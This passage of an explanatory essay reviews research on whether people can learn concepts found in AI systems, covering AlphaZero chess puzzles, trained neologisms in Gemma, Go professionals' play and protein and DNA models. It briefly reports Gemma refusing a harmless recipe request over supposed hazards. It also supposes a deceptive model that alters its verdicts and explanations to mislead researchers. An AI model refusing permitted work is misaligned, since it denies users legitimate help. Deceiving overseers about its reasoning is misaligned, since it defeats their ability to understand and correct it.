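One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before seeing the solutions and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues show two of the four puzzles that the player missed in the first phase.

In the first example, the grandmaster played the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. This reaches the position the grandmaster was aiming for, except that Black has had a free pawn move. The extra move hurts Black because it weakens the squares around the king. In one line, White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which on the usual scale means giving 9 points of material for 6. White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but losing if it isn't.

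In the second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move and spends several turns regrouping. White then advances and sacrifices the pawn in front of its king to open the position. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural".

What the two plans have in common is hard to see, and the researchers admit that it may not be immediately clear. They describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, which could describe many good moves.

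The researchers tried to interpret the new vector using a graph that links it to familiar concepts. It had positive links to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. There was also a negative link from space to the new concept, which they explained by saying that space is easier to gain when you have little of it. These explanations fit the two puzzles, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the links, and they might have found equally plausible explanations for a different pattern.

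The improvement itself is weak evidence for this one concept. If two correct answers fall at random among eight puzzles, both will land in the last four with probability

(4 × 3)/(8 × 7) ≈ 0.21.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. Scores on two concepts fell after teaching, but this doesn't mean that people can't learn them. One difficult puzzle in the second set of four could have caused the drop, as could a player overthinking a simple position. The researchers also gave everyone a fixed amount of time and suggest that more time might have produced deeper insights.

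### New ideas, or old ones weighed differently

The players' comments are in some ways better evidence of novelty than their scores, because few people know more about what strong players already think. They called some of the ideas "something new", and one said the idea in another puzzle was very nice but hard to spot. However, players could make either comment about a surprising use of a familiar idea.

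*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* makes this objection about the bishop move. It argues that grandmasters often know the relevant idea and see it on the board, but reject the move because they miss something important several moves later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but it is hard to work out that the pawn on h6 will make a queen sacrifice possible, and AlphaZero calculates much better than people do.

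This explains why the players missed moves in the first phase better than it explains their improvement, because nobody gets much better at calculating by studying a dozen puzzles. Perhaps the solutions taught the players which moves were worth calculating. That would be real learning, but they may only have learned to pay more attention to ideas they already had.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people in how much weight it gives familiar concepts, when it applies them and how it combines them. For example, it gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In another of their puzzles, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero moves the queen back and starts shifting its pieces to the other side of the board, which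 is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Every part of this plan, including abandoning the attack, is familiar.

They also point out that people and AlphaZero play for different reasons. AlphaZero trained to find the best move, whereas a grandmaster may choose a slightly worse one because it will give a tired opponent trouble. This is another reason an idea can be common in AlphaZero's games and rare in human ones even though humans already know it.

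None of this contradicts the researchers' main claim, because they count new reasoning with old concepts as "superhuman knowledge." But it casts doubt on the stronger claim that the concepts themselves are new. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that the network contains many human concepts, and giving those concepts different importance than humans do could explain much of what surprised the champions.

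Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" in an abstract on their Oxford research group's website. In the paper, they say that the result is only a proof of concept and that statistical conclusions will need a larger study.

### Follow-up work

Other researchers have reused parts of the method. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the comparison of preferred and rejected lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and trains sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish the two. The paper's code is public. The study doesn't test whether people can learn the features it finds.

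*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) adapts the search for a small vector to concepts that people have labelled. Instead of requiring every inequality to hold, it minimises

λ‖v‖₁ + average of max(0, v · r⁻ − v · r⁺),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are activations for boards with and without the concept. This lets the vector get some pairs wrong, which is useful when labels are imperfect. As printed, though, it has the same loophole as the original, because v = 0 makes both terms zero.

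Nobody appears to have repeated the study with grandmasters. Outsiders can't rerun the search on AlphaZero because its code and games belong to Google DeepMind. The players' individual answers are also private. But Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used, so anyone who can recruit enough strong players could repeat the teaching experiment and add a control group.

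## Confirming a concept by teaching, naming and prediction

The four grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's ideas from solved puzzles, without names or descriptions. Other researchers have tried naming machine concepts, having models explain them, and looking for their effects in professional play and medical data. These tests don't require people to have labelled the concept beforehand, but each confirms something different.

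### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should invent words for machine concepts, because familiar words bring human meanings with them. A good word also has the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, while "thing" is too general to convey much. They think interpretability research often misses this middle level, since it either traces a network's calculations in detail or looks only at its outputs. Words can also be combined, so a user with a word for what a model treats as a good answer could ask for a short answer that is good in that sense.

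One objection to naming a new concept is that a long enough description in existing words would work just as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but say it would be clumsy, like having to describe a house every time you mention one. This is a good argument that names are convenient, but it doesn't support the claim in their title that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary, because a clumsy description can still be understood. They also acknowledge that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it.

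In a small experiment, Google's Gemma model rated its own answers, and a new word was then trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-rated answers. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely good" in the new sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The answers it rated lowest were often refusals, so the word did reveal something about how the model judges answers.

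### Training a word into a frozen model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed this method further. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word it can read. The researchers add one new embedding, e, and freeze the rest of the model. They then add a request such as "Give me a zib answer" to ordinary questions, where "zib" stands for the new word. Each question comes with an answer that has the property they want and one that doesn't. Training chooses e to minimise

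average loss(question containing e, wanted answer, unwanted answer).

The loss falls as the model gives the wanted answer a higher probability, in absolute terms and relative to the unwanted one. Since only e changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

They taught a small version of Gemma seven words, for properties such as brevity, flattery and wrongness, with 2,100 training examples each. On 100 new questions they measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each word closed:

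(score with the word − normal score) / (training score − normal score).

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. The word closed 98% of that gap, so the average fell to about two sentences per answer.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant, although it had never seen definitions of them. It described "wrong" answers as lacking complete, coherent or meaningful content, and compared them to "a digital shrug". To check a description, they used a method they call plug-in evaluation, which puts the description in the prompt in place of the new word and measures whether the model behaves the same way. For the longer descriptions, a stronger model, Gemini, condensed Gemma's replies to 12 questions into one instruction. The table shows how much of the gap each version closed.

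| Property | New word | Description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Overuses "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work surprisingly well, but they may not come entirely from Gemma's self-knowledge. Gemma's replies sometimes displayed the property as well as describing it, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected this in the case of "like". A description could therefore be based partly on how Gemini interpreted Gemma's behavior.

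The researchers call some of the synonyms "machine-only" because they affect machines consistently but seem unrelated in meaning to a human reader. In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

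That judgement relies on the researchers' sense of English. A person who is asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing. Google built both models, so similar training could explain why they share the association. Brevity is a familiar concept, and only its link with "lack" is strange.

Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description works on a machine, so a description can do well without helping a human understand anything. "Lack" did reasonably well on the test, yet a person who read only that word wouldn't know what it did to the model.

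The seven properties were all human concepts that the researchers had chosen. The researchers also trained a word for a property defined by a machine, namely that Gemini would give the answer a higher probability than a reference answer. With this word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But with a word for "short", trained alongside it, Gemma produced them 72% of the time, so much of the property may be brevity. The new word also helped when the researchers asked for answers with more numbers, and few of those answers were short, so length isn't the whole explanation. The experiment didn't require a person to learn the property.

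### Teaching by conversation

Kim and colleagues propose a test that does involve people. In what they call agentic interpretability, a language model teaches someone about itself over a long conversation. It keeps track of what the person knows, offers explanations without being asked, and quizzes them to find misunderstandings. In one hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk would notice that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with positional play, and design puzzles accordingly.

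To find out whether the teaching has worked, researchers show the person new cases and ask what the machine would decide. If f is the machine concept and x is a new case, the person's prediction ĉ is correct when

ĉ = f(x).

Here f might be whether the model would call an answer good, or whether a chess position contains a concept identified so far only by a number. Researchers find the correct value of f by running the model. When they can't, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring a practical outcome instead, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

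A high score after teaching shows that a person can follow the concept, but not that the concept was new. Showing that it was new would also require low scores before the teaching, both from that person and from other people who know the subject well. The test also needs enough questions that a high score is unlikely to come from guessing. Someone guessing on yes-or-no questions has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, but a 31% chance of getting at least three out of four right.

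One objection is that the model may describe itself wrongly. Kim and colleagues accept that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't explain the rules. They hope the person and the model can work out the answer together, for instance by asking what the model would do in hypothetical cases.

The prediction test is another safeguard because it scores people against the machine's verdicts, not its explanations. Suppose a model's explanation is that it rates flowery answers higher, when it actually rates long answers higher. A person who believes the explanation will make mistakes on answers that are short and flowery, or long and plain. But if only 10 of 100 new answers fit either description, the person will still score 90%. The test will expose the false explanation only if researchers include enough cases where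 it and other plausible explanations lead to different predictions.

The test also needs a control group, because a person may learn to predict the model from the examples in the conversation and ignore a useless explanation. Researchers could check this by giving other people the same examples without the explanations.

A deliberately deceptive model is harder to deal with because it might change its verdicts as well as its explanations. Kim and colleagues recommend examining a model's internals directly when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's activations while it explains what has changed. A false explanation would then have to match what researchers could see inside the network.

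Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments with human learners. Such experiments would be expensive and hard to repeat because every conversation is different. They suggest using language models in place of human learners during early development, but a concept that a language model can learn may still be too difficult for people.

### What Go professionals learned

Professional Go players have been able to learn from programs much stronger than they are since AlphaGo's victory in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues looked for the effects in more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021.

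The study measured the quality of a decision by using a strong program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after the move played with the chance after the program's own choice. If the chances are 47% and 50%, the move played was three percentage points worse. The study also measured novelty, based on moves that hadn't appeared in earlier games. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made better decisions and played novel moves more often, and novelty became associated with higher decision quality.

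These measures don't easily separate learning a concept from memorising moves. A program judges the quality of the moves, so a player who memorises what a similar program recommends will score well without understanding why those moves are good. Novelty doesn't rule out memorisation either. It is measured against earlier games played by people, so a move that a professional copied from her computer the night before would count as novel the first time she used it.

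*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the share of human moves matching the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The rise suggests copying, but players who had understood the program's ideas would also choose more of its moves.

The timing suggests that watching AlphaGo's games wasn't enough to improve human players' decisions much. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) notes that AlphaGo and its successors revealed only their moves, while a later program let players see the reasoning behind each move. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes research in which decision quality stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than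 two years, after a gain of about two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

The same review describes a natural experiment with Go players in the South Korean army who had no access to these programs. They didn't improve significantly, unlike their peers with access. Military service may have held them back in other ways, but the comparison is better evidence than the timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. It still doesn't show what the players with access learned, because a program makes both memorising and understanding easier.

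Memorised moves should matter most in the opening, before games diverge. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 human games played since 1600 and found only a modest, short-lived disruption to openings after AI arrived. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because Beheim mainly measured the first two moves, and most of the programs' new ideas come later.

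Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, which takes in much more than anyone could memorise. They measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. To do so, they added a stone at a random empty point many times over and had KataGo estimate how ownership of each area would change. Groups and contested areas whose ownership changed together got a stronger link, with further adjustments for distance and size. "Tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links. If n groups are all linked to each other with strength w, it equals

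(n − 1)w,

so it is higher when one move can affect many parts of the board.

Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its old level. Simple habits, such as how far players place each stone from the last one, don't seem to explain the increase. Modern professionals may therefore have learned something general from the programs about leaving several fights unresolved at once. But the increase began about eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were still weaker than professionals, so superhuman AI can't be the whole cause. Leaving fights unresolved is also an old idea in Go, and players may simply have become more willing to do it.

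Researchers could use Kim and colleagues' prediction test by showing professionals unfamiliar positions, chosen so that memorised sequences wouldn't help, and asking which of two moves a program would rate higher. If players who had studied with the program did better than equally strong players who hadn't, they would have learned more than a list of moves.

### Features from biological models

In biology, researchers can test a network's feature on new samples or in a laboratory if they can describe it well enough to measure. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a feature can be active on only some of them. Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 concepts, such as binding sites and structural patterns, from the protein database Swiss-Prot.

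They scored each match with

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the feature's active positions that have the label and R is the share of labelled cases that the feature finds. A match counted if F1 was above 0.5 on both a validation set and a separate set of proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 of about 10,000 features passed, and the features matched up to 143 different concepts. Individual neurons did much worse, with at most 46 matches per layer.

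The researchers also ran the method on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. This copy produced hundreds of features for particular amino acids but none for the Swiss-Prot concepts. The control is important because Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that features from language models with random weights can be easy to label. The matches to Swiss-Prot concepts evidently depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

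A matching label can still be much broader than the feature. One feature is active on two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Everything it marks is in such a region, so its precision is 1. But it marks only 1.1% of the labelled positions, which would make F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou count a whole region as found if the feature marks any part of it, which raises F1 to 1. This is a fair way to show that the feature and the label are related, but as with the "legal text" label, it doesn't show what the feature represents.

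Swiss-Prot labels cover less than 20% of the features, and Simon and Zou say that some of the others might represent new protein motifs. But an unlabelled feature may already be known to biologists. Simon and Zou identified one unlabelled cluster as detecting glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes. For the features that did match labels, they checked the results themselves on held-out proteins. This confirms known concepts in new data, but confirming a new motif would require a laboratory experiment showing that it has a function in a real protein.

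The company Goodfire turned a feature of an AI model into a medical test. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a model built by the neuroscience company Prima Mente. A classifier based on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length. Earlier research had linked the disease to chemical marks on DNA (methylation), but not to fragment length.

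Goodfire then built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths. It calculated seven measures in each of 354 DNA regions (2,478 candidates) and kept 11 that were consistently useful among 81 people from an Oxford study. It tested the classifier on 25 people from a different group. The table gives the probability that each classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, where guessing would score 0.5.

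| Information used | Score on the new group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

New data gave fragment length some support, since its interval lies above 0.5. But with only 25 people, the two intervals overlap too much to show that it works better than methylation. Goodfire warns that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease.

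Goodfire's final classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's patients. The company takes this as a sign that the classifier may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that didn't work on data from another study would get the same result. A more informative test would use samples from Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients that had been processed the same way.

The people who checked the finding also had an interest in it. Goodfire did the analysis, and its customer page lists Prima Mente as a client. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is underway, but an outside team with its own patients would provide a stronger check.

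Even if the finding holds up, fragment length isn't a new concept, because cancer researchers already use it. As with the retinal differences between men and women, the network pointed to a new use for something people could already measure. This is probably not a coincidence, since Goodfire could identify the nine features only because they tracked a known quantity. If the features had tracked something nobody had measured, building a simple test from them would have been much harder.

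### Only learnable concepts can pass

A test that requires people to learn a concept can confirm only concepts that people can learn. Suppose one system has ten new concepts, all learnable, and another has 1,000, of which only ten are learnable. If the test detects 80% of learnable concepts, it will confirm about eight in each system and provide no information about the second system's other 990 concepts.

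The grandmaster study selected for learnability twice. It kept only concepts that another network could learn, then taught them to some of the best chess players in the world. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim approve of choosing such strong players, citing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when a task is just beyond what they can do alone. The choice is sensible, but it favours concepts close to what champions already know. Success with these concepts is therefore weak evidence for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a machine.

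Testing machine learners as well as people would help to explain a failed lesson, which doesn't by itself show that a concept is alien. If several networks learned a concept from examples and applied it correctly to new cases, but many well-taught people couldn't, that would be good reason to think the concept was real and unusually hard for humans. New words could also help, because people can use a word that reliably changes a model's behaviour without understanding why it works.

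Researchers could also measure how much people have yet to learn about a network. They could build a simple model from everything people have understood about it, as Goodfire did with fragment lengths, and compare the model's accuracy with the network's on new data. If the network did better, the gap would show how much the simple model was missing, but not whether any of it was alien.
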